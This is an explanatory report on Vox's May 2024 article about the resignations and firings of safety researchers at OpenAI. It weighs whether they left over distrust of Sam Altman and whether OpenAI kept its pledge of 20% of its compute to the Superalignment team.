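# Vox's "I lost trust" report on the departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team

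## The article, the team and the people who left

On 17 May 2024 the American news site Vox published Sigal Samuel's article *"I lost trust": Why the OpenAI team in charge of safeguarding humanity imploded*. Samuel argued that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was losing its most safety-conscious employees because they had lost faith in its chief executive, Sam Altman. She contrasted this with popular speculation on social media that the company's chief scientist had left after seeing a terrifying technical breakthrough.

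Both leaders of OpenAI's main long-term safety team had resigned three days earlier, and news of the team's closure came out the same Friday. Vox also published an article that day by Samuel's colleague Kelsey Piper about the contracts OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Samuel's article discusses the contracts too, but focuses on why people left.

### The Superalignment team

Readers need to know a few terms to follow the story. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter commits the company to developing it in a way that "benefits all of humanity" (Fortune, 2024). Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than any human. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Compute is computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips.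 AI companies need it to train, run and study models, so safety researchers depend on it as much as product engineers do.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work on aligning superintelligence. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes OpenAI's warning that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Jeremy Kahn's (2024) investigation for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes the company's admission that it had no solution for steering or controlling such a system. People mostly correct today's models by judging their output, which gets harder as that output goes beyond what people can evaluate.

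OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the compute the company had already secured. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI smarter than they are.

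The Superalignment team was small, with about 25 people when it closed, according to Kahn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts it at about 20 in *OpenAI: Exodus*, based on an interview Leike had given six months earlier. OpenAI employed other safety staff, but Mowshowitz describes their work as mostly "mundane" safety with an easy business case. Research on controlling machines that did not yet exist had no such case, which is why what happened to this small team drew so much attention.

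### The firing of November 2023

Four months after the team's launch, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal, and his fellow directors chose him to break the news. The only reason the board gave publicly was that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

The staff revolted, and their threat to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, en masse helped force the board to relent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. Altman had his job back within days. Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part. He and several others who had acted against Altman left the board. By The Decoder's account, a law firm later investigated and exonerated Altman.

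When Samuel wrote her article, the board's official explanation was still that one phrase about candour. Fuller accounts of its reasons came later. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, said on a podcast in late May 2024 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without warning its own board. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had "on multiple occasions" given it inaccurate information about safety processes. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (2026) reported in The New Yorker that Sutskever had compiled roughly seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary for fellow directors before the firing. These memos included a list of Altman's patterns of behaviour, and the first item was "Lying".

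Sutskever remained an OpenAI employee after Altman's return but stayed away from the office. According to Charlene Badasie's retelling of Samuel's article in *OpenAI Safety Employees Leaving Company, We're Sure That's A Good Thing*, he worked remotely on alignment during these months. But Kahn's sources told him that Sutskever had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving and played no role in directing it. If they are right, Leike had been running the team alone for about six months when both men resigned.

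### Seven departures

Samuel counted the two leaders and "at least five more" safety-conscious employees who had quit or been pushed out of OpenAI since the firing. The Decoder, citing Vox, names all seven. Lawfare places two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, on the company's AI governance team, which was separate from Superalignment. Most of the dates below come from Mowshowitz.

| Person | Work at OpenAI | How they left | Date |
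|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | Resigned | 15 February 2024 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment researcher | Dismissed over an alleged leak | 11 April 2024 |
| Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment researcher | Dismissed over an alleged leak | 11 April 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI governance researcher | Resigned | By 18 April 2024 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | AI governance, on policy and legal questions | Resigned | Between November 2023 and mid-May 2024 |
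| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | Resigned | Announced 14 May 2024 |
| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-leader of Superalignment | Resigned | Announced 14 May 2024; last day 16 May |

Samuel wrote that OpenAI had been losing such people for months and was now "positively hemorrhaging them". The first description is more accurate, because only two of the seven resigned in the week of the article and Saunders had been gone for three months. Some commentators made the departures sound even more sudden. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, posted on 15 May that Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders had all departed "over the last week or so".

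Still, five of the seven people who left were from Superalignment, including both of its leaders. Losing five people in three months is hard for a team of that size.

The two dismissals fit Samuel's explanation less well than the resignations do, because being fired is no evidence that someone had lost faith in Altman. Mowshowitz read Samuel as suspecting that the alleged leak was an excuse. He himself thought the breach sounded technical and harmless, but acknowledged that outsiders could not know what had leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his own account of the dismissal on a podcast. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI had not responded to it more than a week later.

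Others counted the departures differently. Mowshowitz left out O'Keefe, because his work on policy and law was not clearly safety work, and added Ryan Lowe, who had worked closely with Leike. This is a little inconsistent, since Mowshowitz kept Kokotajlo, who belonged to the same governance team as O'Keefe. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers from several teams who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. Six names are on both Samuel's list and Mowshowitz's, and the disagreement over the rest matters little.

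Mowshowitz also pointed to three senior people outside safety who had left within weeks: the head of non-profit and strategic initiatives, the head of social impact and a vice president of people. He took their departures as a sign of trouble well beyond long-term risk, though ordinary turnover at a fast-growing company could also explain them.

### From 14 to 18 May 2024

OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-4o, on Monday 13 May. On Tuesday Sutskever announced that he was leaving after almost a decade. He said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under leaders including Altman, and that his next project meant a lot to him personally. Altman called him a dear friend and named Jakub Pachocki as the new chief scientist.

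Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned" and gave no thanks or reason. Reports disagree about the day. Christiaan Hetzner (2024), whose *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* appeared in Fortune early on Wednesday morning, dates the post to Tuesday, as Samuel does. Popular Science gives 15 May. Kahn says Leike resigned on Friday, the day Leike explained why he had left and wrote that the day before had been his last at the company.

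Leike explained his departure in a long thread on X on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and promised a longer reply.

OpenAI confirmed the same day that the Superalignment team no longer existed. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported OpenAI's statement that its other research teams would take up the work and that this change had begun "weeks ago". By that account, the company was already folding the team into others when its two leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned. Kahn reports instead that they resigned first, and that the company then told the remaining staff it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

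In Badasie's retelling, Samuel's article describes a team that was much weakened but not closed, under a new head, the co-founder John Schulman, who already had a full load of work on the safety of current products. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum log of the week, also names Schulman as the likely successor in its first entry, then records on Friday that the team had dissolved. Schulman probably inherited the work without a separate team to do it.

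Both Vox articles appeared that Friday. In hers, Piper reported that the exit agreement barred former employees for life from criticising OpenAI, and that those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted her article on his blog the same day. On Saturday 18 May Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their longer reply to Leike. They defended the company's record and wrote that it would be acceptable if safety requirements delayed releases. In a separate post Altman apologised for the equity provision, which he said he had not known about.

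### How Samuel sourced the article

The title comes from Kokotajlo, the only former employee who criticised the company to Samuel under his own name. He told her that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He could speak because he had refused to sign the exit agreement, though The Decoder notes that the confidentiality terms he accepted when he was hired still limited what he could say. He was a governance researcher and had never belonged to the Superalignment team named in the headline.

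Samuel attributed the loss of faith in Altman himself to unnamed "sources familiar with the company". One person "with inside knowledge" described "trust collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". She used a similar phrase to introduce another quotation, about a "loss of belief" in what OpenAI said it valued, which could be from the same person. Kahn, writing four days later about the team's compute, was more exact about his anonymous sources. He had half a dozen, and he recorded where one disagreed with the rest. Samuel explained that she had few named sources because the exit agreements made speaking openly very expensive.

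The rest of the material was public. Samuel used the resignation posts, the history of the firing, and Altman's attempts to raise money for a chip-making company from governments such as Saudi Arabia's. Michael Tsai (2024) reproduces the passage on the fundraising in *Sutskever and Leike Out at OpenAI*. Leike's thread, the most significant public document of the week, criticises OpenAI's leadership but, as Mowshowitz observed, does not name Altman. The public record therefore supported a complaint about the company's priorities, but the article relied on the anonymous insiders to extend that complaint to Altman's character.

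Piper wrote that she and Samuel had both contacted OpenAI while reporting. According to The Decoder's account of the Vox reporting, OpenAI said it had not cancelled the equity of anyone who declined to sign an exit agreement. That reply does not address the charge that staff had stopped trusting Altman.

Vox appears to have revised the article within a day or so. Its URL is dated 17 May, while a blog on ethics and psychology that later reposted the opening gives 18 May. Badasie's summary, which credits Vox as its source, includes a statement about the equity provision that Altman made on the Saturday.

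On 29 May, twelve days after the article appeared, Vox Media, the site's parent company, agreed to license its current content and archive to OpenAI. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) broke the news. TechCrunch's *'What's in it for us?' journalists ask as publications sign content deals* (2024) reports that the company's journalists were surprised to hear of the deal only moments before, so Samuel could hardly have disclosed it on 17 May. The blog's July repost doesn't mention the deal, but it reproduces only the first few paragraphs, and a later disclosure could appear elsewhere in the article. In any case, a commercial tie would have given Vox a reason to go easier on OpenAI, which the article did not do.

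## Whether safety staff left because they lost trust in Altman

Samuel's explanation of the departures rests on three claims:

1. Several safety-minded people left OpenAI within a few months.
2. They left because they had stopped believing what the company's leaders told them.
3. They had stopped believing it because of Altman's conduct.

Almost all of the departures are well established, but the reasons for them are harder to determine, partly because people use "trust" to mean different things. One employee might think that Altman lies. Another might think him honest but doubt that he and his colleagues can handle AGI responsibly. A third might have neither complaint but want the company to put safety ahead of new products. All three could say they had lost trust in the leadership, but only the first fits Samuel's argument exactly.

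### What Kokotajlo and the insiders said

Kokotajlo's remark about losing trust ends a slightly longer statement that The Decoder reproduces. He had joined OpenAI with "substantial hope" that it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, but it "slowly became clear to many of us that this would not happen". He complains that the leaders could not handle AGI responsibly, but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He blames "OpenAI leadership" without naming Altman, though a complaint about a company's leadership almost certainly includes its chief executive. "Many of us" means he thought colleagues agreed with him, but he gave no names or numbers.

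Kokotajlo later told The New York Times that he had raised the matter with Altman himself, urging him to "pivot to safety" and spend more time on guardrails than on making the technology smarter. Kokotajlo did not prevail in this disagreement about priorities.

In August 2024, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, the first of the seven to leave, wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, a state bill to require safety testing of AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. The Decoder quotes the two men as saying they resigned because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly" develop AI. The word "honestly" goes beyond what Kokotajlo had told Samuel. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI's Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* quotes their criticism of Altman, by name, for repeatedly calling for AI regulation and then opposing it "when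 actual regulation is on the table". His opposition to the bill can't have been a reason for resigning, because both men had left months before. Someone can also favour regulation and dislike a particular bill.

The letter matters most because it gives Saunders's reason for leaving. According to Mowshowitz, Saunders posted a short note about his work at OpenAI when he resigned in February, but gave no reason and answered "no comment" when someone asked for one. After the letter, two of the seven had said under their own names that they left because they had lost trust. Kokotajlo told Fortune the same month as the letter that nearly half of the staff who once worked on long-term risks had left, but he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

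The charge of dishonesty in Samuel's article comes from the insiders she did not name. One of them described no longer believing that when OpenAI says it will do something or values something, "that is actually true". The insider was questioning the company's honesty rather than Altman's in particular. According to The Decoder's account of the Vox reporting, insiders also accused Altman personally of being manipulative and of acting against his public statements on AI safety. Readers in May 2024 could not check either accusation.

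### The chip company

One of the actions the article attributed to Altman could be checked. Samuel wrote that he had been raising money from "autocratic regimes like Saudi Arabia" for a new company to make AI chips, and that this alarmed safety-minded employees. She reasoned that more chips would speed up the technology, and asked why someone who cared about building it safely would be in such a hurry to get them.

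Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an essay on Altman's return to OpenAI, supports most of this. It says he was trying to raise money for an AI chip company from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), but it does not name Saudi Arabia. The fundraising therefore looks real, though there is some doubt about which governments Altman approached.

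Altman's wish for more chips is weak evidence of dishonesty. Tsai, who quoted the passage on his blog, did not think that wanting chips was a bad sign, and OpenAI's own safety researchers were asking for more computing power. Altman may have sincerely believed that the world needed more chips and that OpenAI could still be careful with them. Employees who wanted AI to develop more slowly had good reason to be alarmed, but their disagreement with Altman here was about speed. By asking whether he "truly cared", Samuel treats that disagreement as a reason to doubt his sincerity.

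### Leike and O'Keefe

Leike also cited priorities in his public explanation, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about "core priorities for quite some time" until they reached a breaking point. His complaints about compute and safety culture concern how the company spent its resources, and he never mentions Altman. Mowshowitz relays a Bloomberg report that Sutskever's departure was the last straw for Leike. Leike had clearly lost confidence in where the leadership was taking OpenAI, but he gave no hint that he thought its leaders were liars.

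His case fits a rival explanation, that the safety researchers had simply lost an argument. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) said the departures might point to a larger divide inside the company, but were at least as likely to be "the last gasp of dissent" over its strategy. Fortune (2024) took a position between this and Samuel's. It said Altman's direct involvement in the departures was unclear, but found it hard to imagine that the tone he set from the top had nothing to do with them. That is reasonable up to a point. A chief executive is responsible for a company's priorities, so people who leave over them are in some sense leaving because of him, but this is a much milder charge than the one Samuel's insiders made.

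O'Keefe's departure is weak evidence for either side. Mowshowitz notes that he left to become director of research at the Institute for Law & AI. That job was close to the policy and legal work he had done at OpenAI, so he could have taken it without having lost trust in Altman.

### The two dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, but could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that Izmailov had already moved from the Superalignment team to work on reasoning. His departure is therefore a less obvious loss to safety research than his inclusion among the seven suggests.

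Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign theft of its models and research secrets "egregiously insufficient". After a major security incident a few weeks later, he shared the memo with some board members, and OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI fired him months later, he said, it told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

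The alleged leak was a separate document about safety and security measures, which Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers. He says OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had already published a similar timeline, that he had removed anything sensitive, and that sharing such documents was normal at the time. Mowshowitz lists another complaint, that Aschenbrenner had told outsiders, including a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project.

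Aschenbrenner also said a lawyer had asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during Altman's firing in November 2023. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return.

If all this is accurate, Samuel was right to suspect that the leak was an excuse. But this is the researcher's own account of his dismissal, and OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. It also describes leaders who had stopped trusting him, though he may well have distrusted Altman too, given that he didn't sign the letter.

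In October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports the researchers' claim that the firings will make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. The later case can't settle what happened in 2024, but both disputes are largely about whether the company punished staff for mishandling information or for unwelcome criticism.

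### Sutskever's farewell and his testimony

Sutskever looked like the clearest exception to Samuel's explanation, because his farewell message expressed confidence in Altman and his colleagues. In the forum discussion *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, one commenter thought such messages "might not be very informative", because people have incentives to say nice things about each other. Someone replied that Sutskever could have said different nice things and left out the part about safety.

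That reply is partly persuasive. The non-disparagement clause in OpenAI's exit agreement forbade criticism but did not require praise. Silence from someone who may have signed is therefore very weak evidence. Saunders, for example, said "no comment" in February but made an open accusation in August. Voluntary praise should count for a little more. Leike's bare "I resigned" was more informative than either. James Miller, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that Leike must have known how people would interpret the lack of thanks, and Leike's thread a few days later confirmed the pessimistic interpretation.

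Sutskever's praise, however, was a poor guide to what he thought of Altman. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit into a for-profit business. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the November 2023 firing, and had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He said such behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely.

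Sutskever said his document was 52 pages long. The roughly seventy pages that Farrow and Marantz described in The New Yorker probably include other material.

Sutskever seems unlikely to have really changed his mind about Altman between the firing and the farewell. He signed the letter supporting Altman's return, but Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that he said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, a motive that has no bearing on whether Altman was honest. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that a lawyer for OpenAI told the court Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the firing, despite attempts to repair the relationship.

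Sutskever had ordinary reasons to be gracious in May 2024. He was about to start another AI company, and he owned a stake in OpenAI that was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified. The stake makes his testimony more believable, since damaging OpenAI's chief executive could cost him a lot of money. But his new company, Safe Superintelligence, is a potential competitor to OpenAI, which makes his testimony less believable.

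The testimony mostly explains why Sutskever wanted Altman gone in 2023, which is not quite the same as why he himself left six months later. He had tried to remove his chief executive, failed, and stopped coming to the office, so he had reasons to leave regardless of his views on safety. Still, there is more evidence that Sutskever distrusted Altman's honesty than there is for any of the other six, and Samuel's sources were right about his distrust when Sutskever's public statements suggested the opposite.

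### Which complaints were about safety

Much of the other sworn criticism of Altman is about how he managed people. Murati said her concern was his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She said he had set executives against one another and undermined her in her job. Asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

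One of Murati's examples concerns safety directly. OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board to review new models before release. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided one model did not need to go through the board. She did not believe him. Her other reported complaints are about how he treated his executives, which suggests that she saw Altman more as a difficult and unreliable boss than as a danger to the world.

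The former board members were more concerned with oversight. Toner testified that the directors acted because of a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board, not a single cause. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but Toner had already made the same complaint on a podcast in 2024. Oversight is primarily a governance matter, but it bears on safety because directors can't restrain a risky release they haven't heard about.

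Sutskever's memos come closer to Samuel's argument. The Trichordist's *@RonanFarrow and @AndrewMarantz*, a blog post on the New Yorker investigation, says the internal memos alleged misleading statements and evasiveness, particularly about AI safety and governance. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) highlights Sutskever's doubt that Altman was the right man to have his "finger on the button" of an AI more intelligent than people. The concerns about honesty and AGI are the same here, because if a chief executive misleads his colleagues, they have no good way of knowing whether he is being careful with something dangerous.

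Altman denies being dishonest. He told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." But when Musk's lawyer asked him under cross-examination whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. He has conceded more about his priorities. He told The New Yorker, in a remark quoted by Tech Brew, that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety, and many of the people who left would have agreed.

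Neither of the formal findings in Altman's favour settles whether he was candid. The law firm that cleared him after the November 2023 firing produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker article, so outsiders can't judge its reasoning. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury did not need to decide whether Altman had lied to his colleagues.

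Most of OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back in November 2023, which The Decoder took as a sign that there was no widespread problem with his leadership. The testimony weakens that inference. Murati thought Altman had deceived her, but she wanted him to stay as chief executive because she feared "the company completely blowing up", and Sutskever signed the letter for much the same reason. Since two of the executives who trusted Altman least supported his return, the other signatures are not good evidence that the staff trusted him.

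## Whether OpenAI neglected the team's work

Samuel also argued that little serious work on the risks of future AI would remain at OpenAI. This was partly a prediction and partly a complaint about how the company had treated the Superalignment team. There is good evidence for the complaint, but the prediction is harder to judge because closing a team does not by itself show that its work stopped.

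### Leike's complaint

In his thread of 17 May 2024, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, Leike wrote that his team had spent the past few months "sailing against the wind", that they were sometimes "struggling for compute", and that it was getting harder to do crucial research. His criticism, including his remark about "shiny products", extended to the whole company. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, with more attention to subjects including security, monitoring, effects on society and alignment, and he doubted that the company was on course to get these right.

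Leike's thread never mentions the 20% pledge, so Mowshowitz goes further than Leike did when he summarises it as saying that OpenAI had dishonoured its public promise of compute. A team with a generous budget could still struggle for compute sometimes. Leike also wrote that more exciting research was coming out soon, so the team was still producing results. The accusation that OpenAI broke its promise comes mainly from other people, and whether it is true depends on what the company had promised.

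### What the 20% pledge meant

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) commits OpenAI to "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". That means 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. But the sentence gives no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or "1% or 2%" for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

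Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's capacity then doubled every year. Over four years, it could do 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in total.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
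| 20 units in total, mostly in year four | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of whatever the company has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The last reading, which people tend to repeat, is fifteen times as generous as the first two, but the words "secured to date" rule it out. On the least generous reading, OpenAI could keep its promise by lending the researchers all its computers for about nine days in the fourth year. Zack Stein-Perlman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also thought the pledge might amount to "quite little in 2027" and was confused about why people considered it big.

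Leike considered the compute pledge large at the time. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes his tweet that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He may have had one of the larger interpretations of the pledge in mind, or may just have been comparing it with what alignment researchers were used to.

Leaving most of the compute until the end would have made some sense. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The team would need far more compute once it had something to scale, but it would still need enough in the early years to find out whether the idea worked.

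### What the team received

Kahn's half a dozen sources all told him the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. It received its compute through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but the sources said senior managers routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

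Mowshowitz also quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for a fraction of the promised compute. TechCrunch's source was a person from the team, who might also be one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

A named witness, Aschenbrenner, supports them. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner* that the pledge "was how a lot of people were recruited" and that there was "a decision to not keep that commitment". He had a grievance against OpenAI, which had fired him, but he had worked on the team from its early days.

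The only published figure for the team's share of compute is a later one. Tech Brew, summarising the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, puts it at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. It doesn't specify whether that is a share of the July 2023 compute or of OpenAI's growing total. If the figure counts chips, the team's share of computing work was probably even lower, since older chips are slower.

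The team lasted about ten months, so only the first year of the example applies to it:

- If the pledge meant 20 units every year, OpenAI broke it by a wide margin. Kahn's reporting is enough to show that.
- If it meant 5 units a year, Kahn's reporting doesn't settle the matter, because 5% is also nowhere near 20%. The New Yorker's figure does. Even if the 2% refers to the doubled capacity of July 2024, it comes to only 4 units.
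- If OpenAI always meant to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, 1–2% is about what the team should have expected at first. The four years run until July 2027, so nobody can yet show that the company has broken this version.

The third reading is a poor defence, however. If OpenAI had planned to provide the compute late, it could have told the team. Researchers who joined because of the pledge had good reason to feel misled, even if its wording allowed a delay.

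Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after Altman's firing in November 2023, which led to the team losing Sutskever, its most powerful advocate and the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortage did exist from the start, it can't simply have been Altman's revenge on Sutskever.

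The sources also held people other than Altman responsible. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team when its requests had failed, and that Murati was among those who made the decisions. Murati had her own doubts about Altman's honesty, so distrusting him evidently did not guarantee support for the team.

### OpenAI's side

Altman conceded Leike's general point straight away. In their longer statement the next day, he and Brockman cited their early calls for international governance of AGI, the work done to release GPT-4 safely, and the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for matching safety work to the risks of each new model. They promised "a very tight feedback loop", "rigorous testing", and continued safety research "targeting different timescales".

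Mowshowitz found nothing new in Altman and Brockman's statement. Its main omissions are compute, the 20% pledge and the closure of the team. Kahn took the statement as a sign that OpenAI would now emphasize testing models in development much more than theories about making later ones safe. That seems right, though Altman and Brockman did name scalable oversight as a problem they still had to solve. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check alone, and it had been one of the Superalignment team's main subjects.

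OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about compute. It answered in public only after five US senators asked, in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) of 22 July, whether it would honour the pledge. The senators listed Samuel's article among the reports that prompted their letter. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise. He specified "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", over several years. He added that the pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", not only to one team.

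The original announcement gives some support for this. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. The compute was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", so other teams working on that problem could fairly have used some of it.

But in its reply OpenAI broadened the pledge to cover safety work in general. The senators had made this easier by asking about compute for "research on AI safety" rather than for superintelligence alignment. In 2023 OpenAI had described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and prevent their misuse. If those efforts count towards the 20%, the company could meet its promise largely by doing work it already had to do to sell its products. OpenAI also gave no figure for the compute it had used so far, which would be needed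 to check the claim.

### Whether the work deserved the compute

Some people didn't think the team's closure was much of a loss. Colin Fraser, one of the sceptics Mowshowitz quotes, said OpenAI did invest in preventing abuse and harmful output, but did not have the resources for basic research into "ill-defined science fiction scenarios". Mowshowitz found this implausible, given how easily OpenAI could raise money. Fraser acknowledged that the company was in an awkward position, because it had made those scenarios a core part of its public message.

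Timothy Lee, who wasn't worried about existential risk either, said he had never understood what the team was doing. He still wanted to know whether Altman had decided that AI wasn't dangerous, that the team had the wrong approach, or that someone was managing it badly. Altman and Brockman didn't answer these reasonable questions in their statement. Any of these reasons could have justified moving compute elsewhere, but OpenAI has mostly maintained that it kept its promise.

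More prominent critics thought the subject premature. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered fears of a threat to humanity overhyped and expected AGI to be decades away. That timeline now looks too long. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Stratechery, 2026), Brockman said that "we're into the AGI era now" and that he thought OpenAI's latest model, or one just before or after it, would meet most people's definition of AGI. The critics could still be right that this team would have wasted the compute, since nobody knows what it would have achieved with the full 20%.

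Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, was a member of the team. In *Openness on OpenAI*, a blog post written the week after the resignations, he asked what share of compute a company should set aside for alignment and left the question open. He described the colleagues he had met as "dead serious" about getting AI right, but admitted that he had mostly met people interested in safety. Aaronson was a temporary contractor with no equity and, as far as he knew, no non-disparagement agreement, so he had less to lose by criticising OpenAI than most of the people who left. His account makes it hard to believe that nobody there cared about safety, but a company can employ many people who care about it and still give the compute to its products.

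### What happened to the people and the later teams

When OpenAI merged the team into others, Schulman took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI reportedly dissolves its existential AI risk team* (2024). Axios pointed out that Google and Meta had also split up their safety teams, and that all three companies said the work should happen throughout the organisation rather than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources and a say in decisions. The Superalignment team is an awkward example for both sides because it was a dedicated team that was publicly promised resources and still could not get them.

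People soon left under the new arrangement too. Schulman had left by late August 2024, about three months after taking over. Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of the 30 or so people who had been working on AGI safety remained. Goldman names seven researchers besides Schulman who had left since the spring. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up".

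The estimate comes from a critic who had himself left in April. It tracks one group of people, so it leaves out anyone OpenAI hired later. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record, but gave no figure of its own. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

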